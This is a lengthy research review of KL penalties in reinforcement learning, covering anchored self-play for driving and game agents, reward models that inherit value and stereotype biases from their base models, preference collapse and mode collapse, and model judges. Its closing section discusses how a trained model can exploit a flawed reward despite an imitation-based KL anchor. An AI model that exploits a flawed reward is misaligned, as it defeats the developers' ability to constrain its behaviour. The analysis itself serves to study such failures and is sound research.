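Self-play also produces odd drivers. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) rewarded simulated cars only for reaching their destinations, and added a KL penalty towards a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. Single cars were then placed among replayed recordings of human drivers in 10,000 new scenes. The collision rate was 14.65% with the penalty and 27.3% without it, though cars trained with the penalty left the road slightly more often.

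Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with far more simulated driving and a reward that also penalised crashes and leaving the road. Thirty minutes of human data cut collisions that were the car's own fault from 2.1% to 0.7% of scenes, and three hours cut them to 0.6%. Of the at-fault collisions that remained with the better anchored policy, 2% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without an anchor. The anchored cars kept longer distances and gave way at junctions, but took 64 time steps per trip instead of 38. Likelihood preserved the courtesy of giving way even though the designers had not included it in the reward. Ten minutes of data was too little, because collisions overall rose even though at-fault collisions fell.

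A pretrained traffic model can also serve as the anchor. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used one for both a KL penalty and an extra reward equal to the log-probability the model assigns to each action. The extra reward favours the most typical manoeuvres more strongly than the penalty alone. Their cars scored 0.741 on a standard measure of realism, against 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best pure imitator.

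These driving tests took place in simulation, and replayed cars cannot react to the agent. The Hanabi and Diplomacy results are more reliable in this respect because the partners were real people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with simulated human partners, but notes that the ultimate check on those partners is play with real people.

### Why the anchor works here

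In most of these projects, the anchor was trained on data from the people the agent would meet, or people much like them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested anchors trained on drivers from a different city. A policy that imitated Boston drivers reached its destination in only 42% of Singapore scenes. One that imitated Singapore drivers kept to the left in Boston and drove into oncoming traffic. Self-play on a map of the new city, with a KL penalty towards the old city's policy, raised success in Singapore to 87–94%. A stronger penalty made the driving more realistic but lowered success. Training from scratch with no anchor reached 99% success, but the driving was less realistic. The reward corrected foreign habits that caused crashes, but Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture remains hard to capture this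 way.

A model trained on web text only partly meets this condition. The people who wrote the text share a language with the model's users, so their grammar and vocabulary match closely. Bakhtin and colleagues say self-play would miss the convention of using English, and a KL penalty towards a language model preserves it. But most of those writers were not answering a user's request. Forum quarrels, advertisements and crime novels follow customs that suit their own settings, and a base model has learned all of them. An SFT model is a better match because people wrote its example answers for the role of assistant.

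The game agents also choose among few options. A unit in Diplomacy has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has over 100 trillion combinations, but the search discards all but 30 of them before the penalty applies. In piKL, those 30 come from a model of human play. The driving agents of Chang and colleagues pick from 200 short movements, and those of Cornelisse and Vinitsky from 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. Each option in Diplomacy is also a recognisable act, such as attacking an ally, and the anchor's probability for it roughly reflects how often people do that in a similar position.

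This condition doesn't hold for language models. They choose among many thousands of tokens, hundreds of times per answer, and there are many ways to word the same lie. No shortlist removes the acts that people would avoid, and a fluent but misleading answer may add only a few nats to the penalty.

Finally, the score in these games is trustworthy because a program can count supply centres, played cards and collisions exactly, so the reward can correct an anchor's mistakes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that cars went off the road more than 12% of the time when replaying their noisy human demonstrations, but 2–4% of the time when driven by the anchored agents. Simulated partners can still introduce errors. The unanchored Hanabi agent averaged 23.19 points when paired with the human imitation it had trained with, well above its scores with people, and Hu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted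 to the imitation's flaws.

The reward models in RLHF have the same kind of flaws, and the exact checks in RLVR do not cover how the model treats its user. Designers of game agents can lower λ so that the score outweighs a bad human habit, but developers who lower β to reduce the influence of a prejudice in the reference model also give more weight to the reward model's mistakes.

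## Reward models that inherit values from Llama and Gemma

The reward model in RLHF is a modified language model. Developers usually take an instruction-tuned model, add an output that gives a single number, and train it on human comparisons of responses. Its starting weights therefore carry over what the model learned in pretraining. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the effect of this starting point as an open question. Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) for two families of models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

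### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave a reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every token in its vocabulary separately as the answer. That meant about 128,000 answers for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. Sorting the scores gives a complete ranking of one-token answers without sampling.

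One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "love". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, with "LOVE" close behind at 3.25, on a scale that ran down to about −11. Across ten models, the choice of Llama or Gemma accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly they ranked tokens. Most of that association disappeared when the analysis also included the models' positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, so the result was only suggestive.

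The 2026 study used the same ten models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, with a more systematic set of words and questions. The words came from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated for measuring values in text. One dictionary covers agency, which means pursuing individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion, which means forming and keeping relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers reworded the original question to produce 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

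When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A preference for familiar words would not explain the reversal, because a model that simply gave those words high scores would rank them highly for both questions. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43, conventionally a medium effect. If the two sets of ranks followed bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher set would rank above one from the lower set about 61% of the time.

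Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words (about relationships) than agency words (about achievement) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the models may score those words differently whatever the question is.

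Public reward models also differ in size and training. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. To show that the difference in values came from pretraining, Christian and colleagues had to examine the original language models and then train their own reward models.

### Two language models read as a reward

They first examined the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for negative questions. So did the versions that had only been pretrained.

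The researchers then looked for the largest differences between the two families without choosing the words in advance. For this they used the same rearrangement as DPO, which works for any two models that give some probability to the same answers. With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the supposed result of training, it becomes

r(y) = β · log( Llama's probability of y / Gemma's probability of y ) + a constant.

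This is an implicit reward, the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama if someone had trained Gemma on it. The formula lets researchers run an exhaustive token search on the difference between two language models.

The raw log-ratio can be large even for tokens that neither model would ever write as an answer. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.1, for a log-ratio of 1.6. A code fragment with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a trillion under Gemma has a log-ratio of 13.8. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In this example, "Freedom" then scores 0.48 and the code fragment about 0.000007. The weighted score is no longer the exact reward in the formula, but it ranks tokens by how much they contribute to a visible difference between the models.

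To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty", and compared the copy with the original. The ten words filled the top ten places under the weighted score but not under the unweighted log-ratio.

The weighted score for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and "Love" was always in the bottom two. The gap generally grew with the size of either model. The pairs reuse ten models and one question, so they are not independent tests, but they make it unlikely that model size explains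 the difference between the families.

### How far preference training removes the difference

In the controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and the same settings. They used about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset and drew sets of 13,000 to 106,000 from a second dataset that didn't overlap with the first. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on the saved copies.

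With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The human comparisons therefore moved the two models closer together. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

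It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the comparisons made little difference. That number may not apply to other models. In an additional experiment, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its preference did not weaken during training and may have grown, and about 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with the other two.

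The researchers also examined two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The gap between them was still large. Their developers had kept the original language-model output and added a term to preserve the model's ability to generate text. This anchors the reward model itself, and it may have preserved the starting model's preferences along with its fluency. The effect of that term is unknown without a matching pair trained on the same data by the ordinary method.

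The controlled runs covered only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and two dimensions of value. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so training all the weights might remove more of the inherited preference. The one-word format is also a limit, since people rarely ask an assistant for one word, but the 2025 study searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some evidence from ordinary text, reporting that reward models rank answers written by their own starting model, or its relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of the preference data they were trained on. Christian and colleagues did not train a chatbot against their reward models, so the size of the effect on an assistant's advice can still only be inferred.

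### Why lowering β does not remove it

Lowering β weakens the pull of the reference model, but a preference inherited by the reward model sits in the other half of the objective. Suppose that people value "Freedom" and "Love" equally as answers, but the reward model's starting weights lead it to score "Freedom" 0.5 higher. The ratio formula for the optimum gives these odds of "Freedom" against "Love":

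| β | Reference gives both equal probability | Reference favours "Freedom" 3 to 1 | Reference favours "Love" 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 445 | 49 |

Lowering β magnifies the inherited preference, because the formula applies to it in the same way as to a preference that people expressed. Raising β moves the odds back towards those of the reference model, which helps if the reference is neutral. But if a developer builds both the reward model and the reference from Llama, as in the third column, no value of β gives even odds. With a Llama-based reward model and a Gemma reference, the two preferences would cancel at a β of about 0.46, but only for this pair of answers. Christian and colleagues write that regularisation "addresses only half the problem". The KL penalty can also add bias, even when the reward is accurate.

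This complicates the Bayesian reading of RLHF, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. If both come from the same pretrained model, the evidence is not independent of the prior, and some pretraining preferences are counted twice. Word frequency is a possible example. Most of the reward models in the 2025 study gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models for prompts asking for the greatest thing and eight for the worst thing, but only two for the best thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model's probabilities may affect the reward. If so, a developer who drops the KL penalty still rewards likely words to some degree.

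### A convenient starting point

Casper, Davies and colleagues anticipated much of this in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They pointed out that developers typically use the same pretrained model as the starting point for reinforcement learning and as the reference for the KL penalty. They argued that a model trained on web text is "a convenient initialization – not a principled one", because web text contains harmful biases about groups of people. They also described how a bias could pass through the reward model. If sounding confident and being correct are correlated in the pretrained model, the reward model may learn to reward confidence itself, and reinforcement learning will then strengthen that bias.

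They classed the problem as tractable because developers could use better pretrained models, but developers also choose these models for accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) found that choosing a different starting model could improve a reward model's performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. A developer who switches from Llama to Gemma or Qwen for accuracy may also change which values the reward model favours, and an accuracy benchmark may not reveal the change.

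Language models trained on preferences also keep traces of the models they started from. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied this with a task from research on politeness. Someone asks an expert how their cake tasted, and the expert privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model chooses the expert's reply from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to conveying the truth, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

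The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets. They trained each model on each dataset once with DPO and once with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for a total of eight runs. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The dataset designed to reward truthfulness and instruction-following raised the weight on information more than the one that emphasised harmlessness. But with every dataset and algorithm, Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on how the speaker comes across.

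All the PPO runs used the same reward model, so the remaining differences between Qwen and Llama in those runs must have come from the models being trained. Murthy and colleagues therefore provide evidence of inheritance by a route other than the reward model. However, one measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker tries to project, ended near 0.7 in all four PPO runs, on a scale where 1 is wholly informative. Under DPO, Qwen ended close to 1. The shared reward model, which was built on Llama 3, may have caused this convergence under PPO, but testing that would require repeating the runs with a reward model from another family. The experiments also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of the instruction tuning that Alibaba and Meta had already done.

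### Harms or only differences

A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love", or the reverse, is not obviously wrong. People disagree about the greatest thing in the world, and neither Llama nor Gemma is a neutral standard for judging the other. Still, someone deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents might get advice that favours one option because of the developer's choice of starting model, and neither they nor the developer would know.

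*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with answers to opinion surveys. It likewise stresses that opinion questions have no correct answers, so the comparison can show only whose opinions the scores resemble. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall but ranked demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Any comparison between Llama and Gemma would miss such shared patterns, because a preference that both families absorbed from similar web text would cancel out. Similarly, combining reward models from several families could average away their differences but not the preferences they share.

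Stereotypes are a clearer case of harm. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models pairs of sentences in which one continuation fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured the stereotype about gender, 12 favoured the one about occupations, and none favoured the opposite in either case. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven its opposite. Across a wider set of 24 models, the family of the starting model was a better predictor than leaderboard rank of how well a reward model avoided racial and religious stereotypes. This evidence is observational, and the families also differ in age, size and the preference data developers used with them.

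The wider set included 11 models trained with DPO, which scored close to neutral on gender and occupation. This may be because a DPO model's score is the log-ratio of its probability for a text to its reference model's, so a stereotype that is equally strong in both models cancels out. The stereotype would still affect what the trained model writes, because that model would still give the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

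A reward model's biases can also come from preference data rather than pretraining. In the 2025 token search, the Gemma-based and Llama-based models from the same developer both gave words for gay and Black people some of the lowest scores as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is the preference data, where such words appear disproportionately in answers that labellers rejected as unsafe. If they are right, training meant to make models harmless produced this bias, and switching to a different pretrained model would not remove it.

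## Majority and minority answers after preference tuning

A reward model with inherited preferences misrepresents what people want, but even a perfectly accurate one can lead to a distorted result, because the KL penalty mixes people's preferences with the reference model's biases. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out how large this distortion can become. They give the example of a restaurant chain that consults a language model to decide between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, which it can't learn from a model that only ever names one dish.

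### A 60–40 split

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that predicts this correctly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of A against B are

[ q(A) / q(B) ] · 1.5^(1/β),

where q is the reference model's probability. The table shows how often the trained model would choose A over B.

| β | Reference gives A 20% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 80% |
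|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 51% | 81% |
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

The tuned model reliably reproduces the split among people only when the reference model is even and β = 1. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, but the reference gives it only 20%. At β = 1, the tuned model gives A 27% of the time. Lowering β to about 0.23 would raise that to 60%, but on a question with the same 60% majority and an even reference, the same β would raise A to 86%. Developers set one β for all questions, so they can't correct each one separately. If the reference already gives A 80%, no β can bring it down to 60%, because the reward can only raise A's share.

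Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model virtually ignores the minority. A small β can cause it, as in the bottom row, and so can a lopsided reference model. If the reference model gives A a probability of 99% and 60% of people prefer B, the model trained at β = 1 still chooses A 98.5% of the time. Dropping the penalty does not solve the problem, because a model that maximises reward alone always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is 51%. Xiao and colleagues also show that using other divergences from the same mathematical family (f-divergences) does not solve it, because the reference model's probability still multiplies the result.

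They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and compared the probabilities to see how lopsided real reference models are. The reference model's relative preference was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect length is partly responsible. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token answer is about 10¹⁵ times as likely as a 150-token answer.

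This comparison probably overstates the danger to minority opinions, because it covers only two exact texts and a model can word the same opinion in a vast number of ways. A model could give one sentence in favour of the vegan dish a tiny probability and still recommend the vegan dish half the time. Measuring preference collapse in the everyday sense would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers on each side, which the experiment did not do.

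### Matching regularisation

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a training objective whose optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences, so that each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)). They replaced the KL penalty with an unknown bonus R, which depends on the probability p that the trained model assigns to an answer, and asked what R would have to be to produce this optimum.

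At an optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This means that r + R(p) + p·R′(p) must be the same for every answer. In the desired solution r equals log p plus a constant, so

R(p) + p·R′(p) = −log p + constant.

The left side is the derivative of p·R(p). Integrating gives R(p) = −log p, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The bonus is therefore the KL penalty's entropy term, with a coefficient fixed at 1. The penalty's other term, the reference model's log-likelihood, must be removed.

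Removing the pretrained model's likelihood from the training objective degraded the text, as OpenAI's early experiments would predict. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the model was choosing its words almost at random. Llama-2-7B did better, at 7.15 compared with 5.48 under ordinary RLHF, but one of its published samples consists largely of the word "thank" repeated. This happens because there are so many possible texts. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which makes about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. For one sensible answer to be as likely as all of those strings together, it would have to score over 200 points more than they do.

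Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back in a smaller role. In the conditional version of their method, text whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold gets only the entropy bonus, and text below it gets the ordinary KL penalty. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which make sense as probabilities of single tokens, since hardly any whole answer is that likely. Above the threshold, differences in reference probability no longer affect the optimum. The method is meant to separate fluency from preference, which requires that a likelihood threshold can distinguish them.

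To test it, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences on pairs of answers. It fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57 nats, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68, but the remaining mismatch is large. A model would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave one answer and the reward model favoured that answer only 21% of the time. At 2.23, the reward model would favour it only 11% of the time.

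The Llama answers also grew from 108 tokens to 254 on average, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The method was meant to protect minority answers, but by this measure it made the output less varied. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be because the threshold concentrates the model on likely text. They used only a reward model to compare the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers matched real people's opinions any better. They want exact matching only where the answer depends on opinion, since it doesn't help anyone if a model gets sums wrong as often as people do.

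### Variety at the usual settings

Many questions have several equally good answers, and a model that keeps giving just one of them shows mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that, at commonly used settings, even a model that perfectly optimised the KL-penalised objective would often not give varied answers, so better training would bring the model closer to collapse.

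Small differences in reward are one reason preference tuning can make some answers very rare. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at β = 0.001, a common value, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The objective would nearly eliminate one of two poems over a 0.1 difference in reward that few people would care about.

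RLVR usually gives all correct answers the same reward. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratios between those answers at any β. If the reference model uses one correct method one-fifteenth as often as another, the optimum does too, so developers can't favor the rarer method by lowering β.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely after tuning, as it did with the gibberish and the sensible answer. In one simulated example, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the lower-reward answer was nearly seven times as likely under the reference model. After tuning, the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.13, but at 0.01 the higher-reward answer is about ten billion times as likely as the other. With many good answers, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

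GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching to forward KL, a common suggestion that penalises omissions heavily, doesn't solve the problem. With a forward penalty, the optimum is proportional to q(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, so answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's ratio. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), by contrast, calls the divergence a neglected key to preserving variety in RLVR. The two positions may be compatible, because a different penalty can slow the loss of variety during training even if its optimum is no more balanced.

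### One or two

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

Under the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the starting model's ratio, but the less common answer disappeared. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. In their simplified model, each step raises an answer's score by its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model writes "1" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and something invalid otherwise,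 with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for an invalid answer. The average reward is 0.8, so the reward for each number exceeds it by 0.2. The score for "1" rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the score for "2" by only 0.04, so the gap between them grows. They conclude that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often the answer has just appeared.

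The remedy of GX-Chen and colleagues uses the reference model instead. They set a threshold for a good answer and pick the good answer z that the reference model finds likeliest. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · log( q(z) / q(y) ).

In the formula for the optimum, q(y) now cancels, so all good answers become equally likely. The adjustment can be tiny. At β = 0.01, an answer one-fifteenth as likely as z gets 0.027 extra reward. In the integer task, many runs with the adjusted reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format.

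Results on open-ended questions were less clear. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests, using a reward model to score its answers, and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave. The untrained model averaged 4.01, and models trained with two standard algorithms averaged 3.96 and 3.88. With the adjusted reward, the averages were 4.14 under a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward one, with standard errors of about 0.25. But every trained model scored below the untrained one on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, and adjusting the reward did not improve that score.

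This remedy also carries a risk when the reward is learned. If the reward model mistakenly gives gibberish a high score, the gibberish counts as a good answer and gets the largest bonus because its likelihood is so low. The adjustment removes the reference model's influence on improbable text, where that influence protects against reward errors. The remedy therefore suits a task with a reliable checker much better than one in which a reward model judges essays.

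### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

Other researchers say that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof. It starts from the same solution as GX-Chen and colleagues, which gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a single answer.

The proof is correct, but "above zero" is a weak guarantee. In the 60–40 example with an even reference model and β = 0.001, B's probability is about one in 10¹⁷⁶, which satisfies the theorem even though B will never appear in practice.

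The claim is more useful as a comparison between training with a penalty and training without one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that learn path-finding, and finds that output diversity keeps falling without a penalty. A penalty stops the probability of alternative steps from becoming arbitrarily small, which preserves some of the base model's variety. It also lowers accuracy on the training tasks somewhat, and it helps only if the base model is already reasonably capable. Korbak and colleagues' argument that the penalty counters distribution collapse is true in the same comparative sense.

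A KL penalty therefore slows the loss of variety, and a strong one can preserve much of it, in the reference model's proportions. The penalty does nothing to make an opinion or method more common if it was rare in the reference model, and at a small β even a slight disadvantage in reward is enough to make it vanish.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far we have assumed that the reward is accurate. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters tend to favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias, and they cite well-established findings in cognitive psychology. To separate this bias from a preference for better answers, they looked at answers that were equally correct. Raters still tended to choose the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability, according to the summary by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Fixes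 Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. More data won't remove such a bias, because a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will have the same bias.

Its effect on training is easy to work out. Let the reward be u(y) + w · log q(y), where u is the real usefulness of an answer and w is the weight that raters put on familiarity. Suppose also that the reference model's likelihood is a fair measure of what they find familiar. The optimum is then proportional to

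q(y)^(1 + w/β) · exp( u(y)/β ).

Likelihood now counts twice, once through the penalty and once through the raters. Suppose two answers are equally useful, and the reference model gives one 80% and the other 20%. An accurate reward would preserve that split. With w = β, the exponent is 2, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and the likelier answer gets 94%. Perhaps surprisingly, loosening the penalty while w stays the same makes the reference model's influence much stronger. If β falls to a tenth of its value, the exponent rises to 11 and the odds exceed four million to one.

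It is less certain how much of the lost variety this explains. *Verbalized Sampling* gives typicality bias a central role, but labellers do not always prefer more typical text. For the summaries in OpenAI's early experiments, the SFT model's likelihood predicted labellers' choices no better than chance. The timing of the loss also suggests other causes. Skobelev and colleagues note that diversity falls most during supervised fine-tuning in some model families, before the model has learned from any comparisons, and during DPO in others.

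The proposed remedy requires no training. The user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. Even a model that always gives its most typical response then has to vary the items, because a typical list doesn't repeat itself. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for as many valid answers as possible produced more diverse answers than asking for one or two at a time. Some of the remedy's benefit may therefore come simply from asking for many answers at once.

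The success of such a prompt suggests that preference training leaves much of a model's variety intact, even though the model tends to give one answer. The prompt doesn't recover all of that variety, though. Liu and colleagues added up the quality of the distinct answers among 50 responses and compared the total with the best possible total. On requests drawn from real conversations, the best of 18 open models reached 23.8% of that maximum. Choosing the best model separately for each request would have raised this to 33.0%.

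### Training on the answers themselves

If the aim is to reproduce a population's answers, developers can also train on those answers directly. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on responses to three large opinion surveys. They measured variety by how often two independent answers to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human answers did. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four models came close to the human rate.

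Two people drawn from a population split 60–40 agree 52% of the time. Two answers sampled from the model in the table with an even reference and β = 0.1 would agree 97% of the time, or 1.9 times as often, so the distortion in that example is of a realistic size. However, the measure doesn't show whether the model favors the same answer as the population, because a model that gave A 40% instead of 60% would also score 52%.

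Fine-tuning can also reduce variety. On programming problems, some models began with more varied solutions than human programmers and others with less varied ones, and training on human solutions moved both groups towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in coincidence rates can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. This divergence measures distance from the people whose answers developers want to reproduce, so there is a much better reason to keep it small than to keep a model close to an earlier model's output.

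### Model judges and predictable stories

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. If preference training makes a model's writing more predictable and also makes the model rate predictable writing higher, each generation of models could reward the next for being more conventional. Earlier studies give some reason to worry, since they found that model judges give higher scores than people do to text the judge can easily predict, but those studies examined only finished models.

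In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers recorded the probability that a judge would pick each story, averaged it over both orders of presentation, and estimated how it changed with the story's predictability, holding length fixed.

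The writing did become more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than stories from their base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24 to 25%. Nearly all of this change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which again suggests that preference data is only part of the explanation.

When asked which story was better, no trained judge was estimated to favor the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than its base model did. The experiment used only ten prompts, so the true shift could be larger, and the researchers put the upper limit at about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop in these two model families, but a weak one could still build up over many rounds of training. The experiment didn't examine comparisons made by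 human raters, so it provides little evidence about their typicality bias.

Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories appeared. It also made them unreliable when asked which story was more creative. With that wording, both base models could usually tell a story from the same words in random order, but every trained judge failed. The Zephyr model after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who used such a judge's creativity scores as a reward would need another safeguard, such as a KL penalty, to keep the words in order.

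## The simulated teacher that learned to stay silent

Many developers hope that a KL penalty will constrain a model's behaviour as well as keep its text coherent. If the reference model behaves like people they trust, anything those people would never do should stay improbable after training, even if the reward favours it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this approach fails when the reference model has only learned to predict the trusted people.

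KL divergence is a sensible choice because it becomes infinite if the trained model ever takes an action to which the reference model assigns zero probability. Other measures of distance are more permissive. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of outcomes, so a limit of 0.05 would let a model do something 5% of the time that the reference model never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. When the reward is flawed, those may be the actions developers most want to prevent.

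### An imitator and the person it imitates

Nobody can write down the exact probabilities of a person's actions, so developers use a model trained to predict them. Like supervised fine-tuning, this training minimises a forward KL divergence, which penalises the model heavily for ruling out actions people take but only lightly for allowing actions they never take.

Suppose a person never presses a certain button and an imitator presses it 1% of the time. KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. Now suppose reward training produces a model that behaves exactly like the imitator. Its divergence from the imitator is zero, but KL(trained model ‖ person) is infinite, because the model sometimes presses a button that the person never presses. Even a model that pressed the button every time would be only 4.6 nats from the imitator. The divergence from the trained model to the person can be infinite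 however close both are to the imitator.

The anchors that preserved human conventions in Diplomacy and driving were also models trained to imitate people. But the scores there were exact, so training could gain little from those models' mistakes.

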